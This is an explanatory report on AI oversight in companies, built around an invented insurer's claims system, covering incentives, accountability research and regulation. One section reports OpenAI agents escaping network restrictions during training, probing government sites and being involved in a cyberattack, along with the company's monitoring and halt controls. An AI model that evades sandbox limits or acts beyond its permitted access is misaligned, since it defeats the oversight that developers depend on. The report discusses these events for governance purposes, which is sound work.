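The chief executive can fix the target by counting only automated decisions that would pass an audit and by leaving suspended classes out of the calculation. Then nobody loses pay for stopping part of the system. The chief executive could also withhold the whole AI bonus in any quarter when the company crosses one of the board's limits, but that gives executives a reason to hide breaches. This penalty is safe only if the people who measure errors report to someone who does not share the bonus.

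### Rewriting the reviewers' bonus

Suppose the insurer pays reviewers £1 for every file they handle above three an hour. One reviewer spends 20 minutes on each file, handles 24 in an eight-hour day and earns nothing extra. A colleague spends 12 minutes on each, handles 40 and earns an extra £16 a day, or about £3,500 over 220 working days.

About 9% of referred files contain a wrong decision, so the faster reviewer, who handles 40 files a day, sees about 3.6 errors. If that reviewer corrects a quarter of them, 2.7 get through. If the slower reviewer corrects 63%, only 1.3 would get through in the same 40 files. The company would then be paying a £3,500 annual bonus to the reviewer who misses twice as many errors. Some reviewers are fast because they are good, but the bonus pays them the same as someone who clicks "approve" without reading.

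Paying for each correction would be worse, since reviewers could earn more by reversing sound decisions. Paying each reviewer for the share of errors corrected sounds fairer, but it would be close to a lottery. The quarterly audit covers about 600 referred files, or 60 for each of the ten reviewers, and only five or six of those 60 contain an error. If a reviewer really corrects 45% of errors, the standard error of the quarterly score is

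√(0.45 × 0.55/5.4) ≈ 0.21

Two equally good reviewers could easily score 20% and 60%.

The audit can measure careful examination much more precisely, because all 60 files give evidence of it. An auditor can check whether the reason a reviewer recorded matches the evidence in the file. For a reviewer who examines 80% of files properly, the standard error is

√(0.8 × 0.2/60) ≈ 0.05

The rewritten bonus therefore pays individuals for how they examine files and pays the team for accuracy. The maximum is still £3,500 a year.

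| Part of the bonus | Maximum per year | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful examination | £1,750 | The share of the reviewer's audited files that show a proper examination |
| Team accuracy | £1,050 | The team corrects at least 40% of errors, and good corrections outnumber wrong reversals |
| Prompt service | £700 | The team keeps its backlog below two days' work |

A reviewer who examines 90% of files properly now earns £1,575 from the individual part, and one who examines half of them earns £875. The careful reviewer therefore earns £700 more, whereas the fast one used to earn £3,500 more. Speed still counts, because customers should not wait weeks for a decision, but no individual gains by rushing. With 12.5 reviewers, the scheme would cost up to £43,750 a year. The insurer could instead add the money to salaries, which would also remove the reward for rushing, without the need to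 score anyone.

The claims manager's bonus has to change at the same time, because a manager who is still paid for files per hour will find other ways to press for speed.

Rewarding this kind of work may help. Several recent studies reviewed by Deng and colleagues found that companies had made good documentation part of some practitioners' performance targets, which motivated them to keep up a laborious task. Documentation is easier to measure than attention, though, so the insurer should expect people's written reasons to improve before their reading of the files does.

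### Four arguments that win leaders' support

Executives who control budgets need a reason to fund AI oversight. Deng and colleagues found, mostly from interviews, that people who do responsible AI work use four main arguments to persuade leaders.

The least controversial argument is that oversight can take less effort than leaders fear. Many studies recommend tools that fit into people's existing work and explain what a measure captures, when a method is suitable and what to do about a bad result. At the insurer, a reason field on the claims screen is easier to ask for than a separate form. This argument removes an objection more than it gives leaders a reason to commit. Better design also can't remove the twenty minutes spent reading a difficult file, because that reading is the oversight itself.

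Practitioners also tell leaders that responsible AI supports long-term profit and reputation by keeping customers' trust, strengthening the brand and reducing future legal costs. Many described this argument as one of their main strategies.

Demand from customers is more immediate. In two of the reviewed studies, work on explaining models' outputs gained support once leaders could see that customers wanted it. An employer that buys group cover from the insurer could ask for the system's error rates before renewing the contract, which would get the sales director interested. But customers can't ask for action on errors they don't know about, and someone whose valid claim the system refused may never learn that it was valid.

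The last argument is regulation. Practitioners present responsible AI as a condition of entering a regulated market, which works especially well in companies where legal and compliance departments already have leaders' attention, as they usually do at insurers. Even the expectation of a law can lead companies to write policies and create roles. The danger is symbolic compliance, Deng and colleagues' term for setting up committees and documents that satisfy a regulator but change little else. They compare it to personnel departments' response to American anti-discrimination law, where formal procedures could become disconnected from real reform.

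#### Where the profit argument fails

Practitioners in many of the studies thought that profit-based arguments were more likely to produce superficial compliance than real change. One study described companies that adopted ethical practices only when they suited their business incentives. The insurer's figures show how this could happen.

Suppose that an average claim is worth £1,000. A reviewer who stops a wrong payment saves the company that amount, so profit is an excellent argument for looking for wrong payments. A wrong refusal is different. If the reviewer corrects it, the company pays £1,000. If nobody corrects it and one customer in five appeals, the company pays those customers £1,000 each and spends another £500 on each appeal, so the expected cost is

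0.2 × (£1,000 + £500) = £300

Leaving the refusal in place therefore saves £700. An executive who accepted oversight purely for profit would have reviewers look for overpayments and ignore refused customers. The company could still report a funded review team in its annual report. Correcting refusals would save money only if fines, lost customers or bad publicity cost the company more than £700 on average for each refusal left uncorrected.

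Defenders of the profit argument can reply that responsible AI work goes unfunded without it. An underpaid reviewer with no time can do little for a customer who has been refused, however good the reviewer's motives. Practitioners rely on the argument because leaders respond to it, and companies already give responsible AI a low priority. Some management scholars go further and argue that companies cannot fully separate their commercial interests from society's, so the financial value of responsible AI belongs in their strategy.

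The reply is right about how to get a budget but leaves open how to spend it. The insurer's head of compliance can use overpayments to justify the extra staff, as long as the agreement also sets the share of review time spent on refused claims. The company's legal duty to pay valid claims is a better basis for that share than profit, because the duty still applies when the savings disappear.

### Whether leaders' commitment changes conduct

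Many consultancies publish surveys to support the seemingly obvious claim that staff follow their leaders, but most of these surveys can show only that committed leaders and good oversight occur together. Similarly, the Conference Board's survey linked clear ownership to heavy use of AI without showing which came first.

Such a comparison can mislead. Suppose 80 of 100 large companies have a committed executive, but only 20 of 100 small ones do. Half of the large companies oversee their AI well because they can afford to, compared with 10% of the small ones, and these rates are the same with or without a committed executive. Then 42 of the 100 companies with a committed executive have good oversight (40 large and 2 small), against 18 of the 100 without one (10 large and 8 small). In a survey, good oversight would be more than twice as common under committed executives, even though their commitment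 made no difference.

Studies inside companies provide somewhat better evidence. One study in Deng and colleagues' review found that some developers had made a habit of testing for fairness, especially where their organisations explicitly supported learning and using fairness tools. This is consistent with the view that leaders can change conduct, but developers who already cared about fairness may also have chosen to work at such organisations.

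The insurer could get stronger evidence from its own departments. If it plans to change every team manager's bonus over the next year, it can draw lots for the order and compare teams whose managers have the new bonus with those still waiting. Because the order is random, managers' enthusiasm could not explain the result. With only a handful of teams, the comparison would be rough but still more informative than asking managers how committed they are.

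### OpenAI stops and restarts its training

Commitment is hardest to keep when it delays a product that competitors are also building. In July 2026, OpenAI's models were involved in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, an AI startup. In response, OpenAI halted some uses of its frontier models in research. On 7 August it decided that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its Preparedness Framework, the company's voluntary policy on severe risks.

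Eleven days later, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. The company wanted time to strengthen its research environments and extend its monitoring, and said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Under its new procedure, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is false. If they cannot, they are expected to stop the activity.

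These safeguards did not prevent another failure. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes an agent in training that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web. On 20 September, it found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

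OpenAI's reason for stopping is a good example of how to write a commitment. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The incident exposed a gap in the network restrictions, which invalidated the argument and gave OpenAI a specific reason to stop. An insurer could similarly write down that its system must never refuse a disability claim without review, and stop the system the first time it does.

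In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed on 28 September that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, though it described full safety cases as an aspiration. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 23 October the company said it had resumed training its most advanced models after tightening security and barring internet access. By November OpenAI had gone further with *Managing frontier AI risk*, which requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. A central system can also stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

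The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, called the August pause a positive sign. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought the effort looked genuine, but said that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify. The article also mentions that several senior safety staff had left.

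Critics' more basic complaint concerned OpenAI's promise in its framework to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical level, until it had specified adequate safeguards. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported in July that the company might already have crossed this line. The complaint became stronger once OpenAI said that Astra might be Critical, because some work on Astra continued under stricter security. OpenAI could answer that it had promised to stop only until it specified the standards, and had now specified them. That may be correct, but the promise is weaker than it sounds if the company can resume work once it has written down a standard.

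OpenAI was also rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports the company's explanation that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were theoretical. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, a safety advisory group makes recommendations that the company's leaders can reject, and a board committee oversees the leaders' decisions. How well the framework can hold back a launch therefore still depends heavily on the executives who want to launch.

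The September pause required a sacrifice from OpenAI, so it is better evidence of commitment than any statement. But OpenAI was also under heavy outside pressure, which makes the evidence less clear. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, while lawmakers and experts were urging laboratories to slow down. The company said it expected to "hit pause" again. A pause under little outside scrutiny would be stronger evidence of its leaders' commitment.

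### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a Responsible Scaling Policy that linked levels of AI capability to required safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this unilateral commitment.

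Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, it had often been unable to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not establish that the risk was high. Second, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards for more capable models. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security against state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have made compliance easy by defining the later safeguards loosely, but that this would have defeated the policy's purpose.

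Competition also mattered. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades in public but does not treat as hard commitments. It also promised to publish risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

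Many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now consider all AI labs' safety commitments worthless, and that many expect Anthropic to make some effort, but not enough to interfere much with its business. The critics have a strong argument, because a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the business. If a company can withdraw the promise as that point approaches, its staff and competitors have little reason to rely on its next one.

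Anthropic's best defence is that a promise that is impossible to keep protects nobody. If it had stopped alone while others continued, companies with weaker safeguards might have built the most capable models. This is plausible, but any competitor in a race would find it convenient to believe, and it was about as true in 2023 as in 2026. In 2023, Anthropic hoped that governments would coordinate the harder safeguards by the time it needed them.

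Anthropic's own account also gives the critics some support. The company wrote that the old policy had pushed it to develop stronger safeguards, including better filters for content that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It had wanted staff to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model, and it says the policy partly achieved this. It now hopes that public goals will exert similar pressure. They may, since missing a published goal is embarrassing, but a delayed launch usually hurts a company more. In August, after OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic told Axios that its commitment to safe development had not changed and that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

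An ordinary company can avoid part of this problem. The insurer can suspend automated refusals without help from a government or its competitors, so it has little excuse for promising less. It should not promise a stop that it cannot carry out alone. The chief executive will still want to relax the rule in a busy month and should be able to propose a change, but the board could require two quarters' notice before any looser limit takes effect, by which time the busy month will be over.

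## Decide who answers for what

Even a limit that the chief executive cannot quickly loosen needs someone to apply it. Suppose the insurer's audit finds that the claims system is wrongly refusing a class of disability claims. The head of claims expects compliance to suspend the system, compliance expects the developers to do it, and the developers are waiting for the head of claims to ask. All three support oversight, but the wrongful refusals continue because nobody suspends the system.

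In many organisations, staff may not know who answers for AI. ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled more than 3,400 of them. When it asked who would be ultimately responsible for AI, 28% named the board or executives, 18% the chief information or technology officer, and 13% the chief information security officer. Another 20% did not know. Auditing and governing technology is part of these people's work, so their colleagues in other departments probably know even less.

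### Five elements that have to match

Accountability for an AI system needs a named owner, a defined decision, the authority to change or stop it, the means to use that authority, and someone to answer to. All five have to concern the same decision, because otherwise one person is held accountable for something that someone else controls.

Unless a named person is responsible for fixing the disability refusals, they continue because everyone waits for someone else to act. A committee or shared mailbox rarely solves this, since each person can assume another is handling it.

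The owner needs to be responsible for a specific decision. If the head of claims is "responsible for ethical AI", nobody can tell afterwards whether that included setting the rules for referring claims to a person. If the head of claims is responsible for deciding which refusals the system may send without review, others can check whether that decision was made.

A reviewer who can only recommend corrections to the claims manager lacks authority. The reviewer answers for decisions the manager makes, and after enough rejections most people would stop recommending corrections.

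An owner can also have authority without the means to use it. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and only 32% thought they could do it within an hour. The insurer's chief operating officer may have the authority to switch off the claims system, but will hesitate if nobody has planned for the 1,000 claims that arrive the next day. The means to act include current error figures, a separate switch for each class of claims, and staff who can take over the system's work.

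Finally, someone has to ask the owner for an explanation. Suppose the chief operating officer loosens the referral rules in March to clear a backlog, intending to restore them in April. If nobody asks about the change, the looser rules could still apply in November.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

A company may be tempted to name an owner without giving that person authority and resources, because those take time and money. That can lead to the situation described in *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019), in which a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash.

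One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the aircraft switched to a mode that gave the pilots primary control. One of them pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled.

This was a basic mistake, but the design made it harder to correct. The controls did not let either pilot feel what the other was doing. When the nose was very high, the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots.

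The certification rules also shifted blame to the pilot. Elish explains that under these rules, an autopilot counted as working correctly if it gave the pilot a specified time to take over, so if the handover went wrong, only the pilot could have failed.

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel. Uber's software had misclassified the pedestrian, and the car's own automatic braking was disabled whenever that software was in control. Video showed the safety driver glancing down before the crash. The local police chief soon suggested that Uber was probably not at fault but the driver might face charges. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and prosecutors brought no criminal charges against Uber.

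Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the press blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer. Elish infers that moral crumple zones tend to form right after a highly publicised accident. The Therac-25 technicians also could not see the fault, whereas the operators in the other cases had more chance to notice that something was wrong, though they lacked the information or power to fix it.

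A few famous accidents cannot show how often operators take undeserved blame. Elish accepts that the operators made real errors and that automation has made flying much safer. But the insurer's reviewers are in a similar position to those operators. If a customer takes a wrongful refusal to a newspaper, the file will contain a reviewer's name and the minute they clicked "approve". It will probably not contain that day's quota or the name of the executive who set it. The insurer could store both with every decision at almost no cost.

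### Whether accountability makes people check

Managers tend to assume that people check more carefully when they have to answer for the result. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that it depends on the arrangement. People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically if they learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. It also helps if the person they answer to:

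- has views they do not know
- cares about accuracy
- asks how they reached the decision
- knows the subject reasonably well
- has a legitimate reason to ask

Few workplaces meet all these conditions. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) found that people who knew their audience's views tended to move towards them, while people who had already committed to a position mostly defended it. A reviewer who answers to a manager known to want fast approvals can please that manager by approving.

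#### Experiments in flight simulators

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured how much people rely on an automated aid they know is imperfect. In one experiment, 80 students tracked a target on a screen while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

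The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other occasions, the aid made a recommendation that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (89 compared with 84), so removing it would have made the results worse.

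Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, tested whether accountability reduces these errors. In a flight simulation, students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. They also checked the automated recommendations more, according to *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023). The experiment suggests that what people answer for matters, which is another reason not to pay reviewers for speed.

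Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that holding pilots accountable in a simulator had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more and make fewer errors, but the researchers found this only in a later analysis. Conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The experiment may have added little accountability because pilots already answer for their flying every working day.

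#### Experiments with AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists accountability among the factors that seem to affect how strong and persistent automation bias is. Recent experiments suggest that simply telling people they are responsible does little.

Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to choose five of ten job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Each person did this for two jobs and had up to ten minutes for each. The researchers planted three errors in each task by making the dashboard overrate two applicants and underrate one. One group received only basic instructions. Another also read a warning that such systems make errors. A third read that European data protection law made them responsible for the decision, that they had to verify the dashboard's assessment, and that they would answer questions about their reasoning.

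In the first task, the people who read the warning opened about 15 pages of detailed information, compared with eight for the group with basic instructions. The group that read about its responsibility opened about ten, which was not statistically different from eight. All three groups chose more than four of the five best applicants on average, so neither message measurably improved the decisions.

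The experiment was too small to rule out a useful effect from the responsibility message, since the 95% confidence interval ran from about four fewer pages to eight more. The task was also fairly easy. Still, the insurer could tell its reviewers which mistakes the claims system makes, as well as that they are responsible for finding them.

People can also shift responsibility onto the AI. In *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (2026), Wiles, Hsu and colleagues gave 813 finance and human resources managers 20 minutes to review five documents with planted errors. The managers read that the documents came from an AI tool, an "AI employee" named ALEX-3 or a human employee named Alex. Across the whole sample, the label made no significant difference.

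Describing the AI as an employee rather than a tool did affect managers whose companies already list AI agents on their organisation charts. When they thought an AI employee had written the documents, they scored about 16% lower at finding errors than when they thought an AI tool had. They also assigned about nine percentage points less of the responsibility to themselves and eight more to the AI. More of them asked for an additional review, even though an unnecessary request cost them money.

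These figures come from a March draft, and HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* reports that the paper appeared in July. Several of the researchers work at the consultancy BCG. About 23% of the managers in the original survey had AI agents on their charts. If the share was similar in the experiment, this result rests on about 190 people, or roughly 60 for each label. The experiment needs repeating, but avoiding the label has little downside. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* reports that calling AI an employee did not make managers more willing to adopt it.

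Rewards and quick feedback had a larger effect in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which describes experiments with puzzles and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. One experiment involved 450 people, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the faulty advice, while the others rejected 20%. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and even the participants who had both failed to reject most of the faulty advice. The design of the reward also mattered in *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), which found that dynamic incentives reduced overreliance on AI, while static ones led people to pursue the reward in ways that hurt their performance.

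None of these experiments cleanly repeats the 2000 study with modern AI. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026), a registered experiment on accountability for AI errors, may come closer, but it is due to run until December 2027.

### Judge the reasoning or the result

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that their message about responsibility failed because accountability improves performance only when people are judged on how they reached a decision (process accountability), not on how it turned out (outcome accountability). This explanation does not fit their experiment well, because they had told participants to expect questions about their reasoning. It seems more likely, as they also suggest, that all three groups felt responsible because everyone in an experiment expects some evaluation.

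Results are a poor measure of an individual reviewer's work, so the insurer's rewritten bonus pays individuals for how they examine files. A reviewer who approved every referred file without reading it would still be correct about 91% of the time.

Under process accountability, people can learn to write convincing reasons without thinking. Outcome accountability can work better when people make many decisions, soon learn how they turned out and can adjust. The insurer's reviewers rarely find out what they missed, but the quarterly audit can measure the results of the chief operating officer's referral rules, which affect 1,000 claims a day. The insurer should therefore judge the executives who set those rules on how many wrong decisions reach customers.

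Each week, a compliance auditor could pick two of each reviewer's decided files at random and ask how the reviewer reached each decision. Reviewers would know in advance that any file might be picked. The auditor should read the files beforehand and should not reveal a preferred answer. At ten minutes a file, these conversations would take each reviewer 20 minutes a week and the auditor 200 minutes for all ten reviewers.

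### Three formal models

#### Effective challenge in American banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance on the risks of relying on models. The Federal Reserve's version was called SR 11-7. It asked banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limits and get something done about them. This depends on three qualities:

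- **Incentives:** the challenger gains nothing from approving the model. Separation from the developers helps, as do suitable pay and culture.
- **Competence:** the challenger has the technical knowledge to find the faults.
- **Influence:** the challenger has enough authority, standing and support from senior managers to get the faults corrected.

At the insurer, a developer who reviews their own model has the competence but a poor incentive. A junior analyst in compliance may have the competence and a better incentive but lack the influence to delay a launch. If the company relies on the head of compliance, who has influence but cannot interpret the test results, it should also pay for someone who can interpret them.

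On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *SR 26-2* (2026) replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance, issued jointly with the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to comply with the guidance and expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing fast. The agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use them.

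Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that banks and their service providers had relied heavily on the old guidance. SR 11-7 is no longer a current rule, but a company can still use the three qualities to choose who reviews its models.

#### The UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime

The British regime focuses on people instead of models. Parliament created it after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for their firms' failures. It has covered insurers since December 2018.

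A regulator must approve senior managers before they take up their posts. Each has a statement of responsibilities, and many firms must also keep a map showing how these fit together. If a firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the senior manager in charge of the area where it happened, but it must prove that the manager failed to take steps that someone in the post could reasonably have taken. Firms must also certify every year that other staff whose jobs could cause significant harm are fit to do them. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed removing the certification requirement from legislation so that regulators could replace it with lighter rules.

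The regime has no separate post for AI, so responsibility follows the business area or the technology. A case without AI shows how this can work. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform, and many customers lost access to their money. Five years later the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure TSB properly managed the supplier that built and ran the platform. An insurer that buys its claims system from a vendor could fail in the same way.

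The regime does well at naming who is responsible and whom they answer to. Its test of reasonable steps also offers some protection from undeserved blame, since a senior manager who did what was possible has a defence. But the regime cannot guarantee that managers have enough reviewers, and those who fear a fine may respond by collecting paperwork.

#### The EU AI Act

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act deal mainly with whether overseers have the authority and means to do their job. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs, override them and stop the system.

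Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a serious enough risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not require the people overseeing the system to have a good incentive, which SR 11-7 put first.

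Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, is broader. As enacted, it requires providers and deployers of any AI system to do their best to ensure that their staff know enough about AI for their work. Later that year, the European Commission proposed replacing this duty with one requiring governments and the Commission to encourage such knowledge, so companies should check the amended text instead of relying on older guides.

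The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to most high-risk uses from 2 August 2026. The 2026 amendments postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. In insurance, Annex III covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. It does not mention claims handling, so the invented insurer's system may not count as high-risk. The insurer would still be wise to apply Article 26's standard when it appoints reviewers.

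### Who chooses which claims people check

A director might ask why people do not check every claim. Suppose a quick check takes six minutes and each reviewer has six hours a day left after breaks, meetings and queries.

Time needed: 1,000 × 6 minutes = 6,000 minutes, or 100 hours a day

Time available: 10 × 6 hours = 60 hours a day

At six minutes per claim, the ten reviewers can check 600 of the 1,000 claims, and the other 400 decisions go out unreviewed. If they checked every claim, they would have 3.6 minutes for each.

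Which 600 claims reviewers check makes a large difference. The 300 claims the system already refers contain 27 of the 30 daily errors, and the other 700 contain three. We assume that a reviewer catches half of the errors at six minutes per claim and a third at 3.6 minutes.

| Claims that people check | Errors that reach a reviewer | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000, at 3.6 minutes each | 30 | 10 |
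| 600 at random, at six minutes each | 18 | 9 |
| The 300 referred claims and 300 others at random, at six minutes each | 28 | 14 |

Under these assumptions, checking every claim catches fewer errors than checking a good selection, even though it sounds the most responsible. The insurer could also check fewer claims and spend 20 minutes on each, but the same 60 hours would then cover 180 claims, fewer than the system refers. In its trial, the insurer set a quota of 24 files a day on the assumption that reviewers would spend all eight hours of a shift on files. If they spend only six, each file gets 15 minutes instead of 20.

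Whoever makes this choice decides which customers get no human check. An owner concerned mainly with overpayments would send different claims for human review than one concerned with wrongful refusals. If nobody owns the choice, the referral threshold a developer set at launch will stay in place by default.

The table below gives each decision an owner and the other elements that have to match it.

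| Decision | Owner | Authority | Means | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many wrong decisions are tolerable | Chair, for the board | Set and change the limits | Quarterly report and audit | Regulators and shareholders |
| Which 600 claims people check | Chief operating officer | Change the referral rules or hire reviewers | Error figures for each class of claim, and a budget | Risk committee |
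| Whether a new version of the system goes live | Head of claims | Delay or refuse the launch | Results of tests on past claims | Chief operating officer |
| Whether to suspend automated decisions in a class of claims | Head of compliance | Stop them without prior approval | A switch for each class and a plan for the backlog | Risk committee |
| Whether the decision on one claim is right | The reviewer with the file | Reverse it before the letter goes out | The whole file, enough time and training on known errors | Head of compliance, for how they examined it |
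| Whether a disputed correction stands | Chief operating officer | Overrule the claims department | The file and the reviewer's written reason | Risk committee |

The head of compliance can suspend a class of decisions but should not restart it, because the chief operating officer has to supply the fix. The head of compliance will also need protection from colleagues angered by a suspension. The chief operating officer's two rows conflict, because upholding corrections makes the referral rules look worse. The risk committee can watch for this by tracking the share of corrections that managers overturn.

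The insurer should test the table against a past incident, such as last quarter's worst error, by asking each person listed what they could have done about it and when. If the head of compliance did not see the figures until six weeks later, that person needs a way to see them sooner, however clear the job title is.

### One owner or several

The case for a single owner is that people do less when they share responsibility. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility, and Kupfer and colleagues note that it can also occur when people share a task with an automated system. A second person may help less than expected. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. A reviewer who knows a colleague will also look at the file may reasonably take less care.

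However, nobody controls the whole of a complex system. Elish cites the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is unclear who is responsible. Making one person answer for the entire claims system would clear up the confusion but misdescribe what happened, because the developers chose the training data, the chief operating officer set the referral rules, and the claims manager set the quota. A single owner of all this, even a more senior one, would be another crumple zone and would have a strong reason to hide bad news.

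The insurer can avoid most of the difficulty by assigning one owner to each decision instead of one to each system. Several people can contribute to a decision, but only the owner makes it, and the owner should have to record serious objections. If several decisions together cause harm, each owner answers for their own part. For example, the reviewer explains how they examined the file, and the chief operating officer explains why the referral rules left the reviewer so little time.

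Shared decisions still make sense when an error would be serious and two people can judge independently. For certain uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 of the AI Act generally requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. The insurer could do the same for refusals of large disability claims, if the second reviewer decides before seeing the first one's answer. With 20 such refusals a day at 20 minutes each, the second review would take nearly seven hours, slightly more than one reviewer's working day.

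Each owner also needs a named deputy with the same authority, because the claims system will keep deciding 1,000 claims a day while the head of compliance is on holiday.

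## Involve staff in designing oversight and persuade the indifferent

The insurer has decided who answers for each decision, but it has not asked its ten reviewers how they would like to do their reviews. They might point out that the medical report is always at the bottom of the file, or that the system keeps misreading the same form. Other employees would have nothing to say, because they see no problem that oversight could solve. The company needs to give employees with suggestions a real say and get the attention of those who are indifferent.

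### Why involvement might help

Staff know things about the work that the people who write the rules do not. Staff who help write a rule learn the reason for it, which helps them handle cases it doesn't cover. They may also be more willing to follow a rule they see as partly their own.

These explanations lead to different advice. If staff knowledge is what matters, the insurer could interview its two best reviewers and get most of the benefit. If hearing the reasons is what matters, a good explanation to everyone might be enough. All ten reviewers need to take part only if a sense of ownership is what matters. Unfortunately, most of the research tests all three at once.

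### The pyjama factory experiment

The classic experiment took place in 1947 at the Harwood company's pyjama factory in Marion, Virginia. When managers moved workers to new tasks, output usually fell and people left. Coch and French tested whether participation would prevent this (*Overcoming Resistance to Change*, 1948). Coch was the factory's personnel manager, and French, a former student of Kurt Lewin, was its consultant.

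*Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018) describes an experiment in which managers changed the jobs and piece rates (the pay per item) of 46 workers. Managers told a control group of 18 pressers that competition made the change necessary, and let them ask questions. A group of 13 folders chose representatives to help design the new jobs and set the production rates. In two other groups, of eight and seven, every worker took part directly.

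The more fully a group participated, the faster it reached its new production goal. The pressers, who had not participated fully at first, held back their output and filed grievances about the piece rate, and three of the 18 left within 40 days. Managers then broke up the group. Two and a half months later, they brought 13 of the pressers together for another job of similar difficulty, this time with full participation, and the group soon reached the required output.

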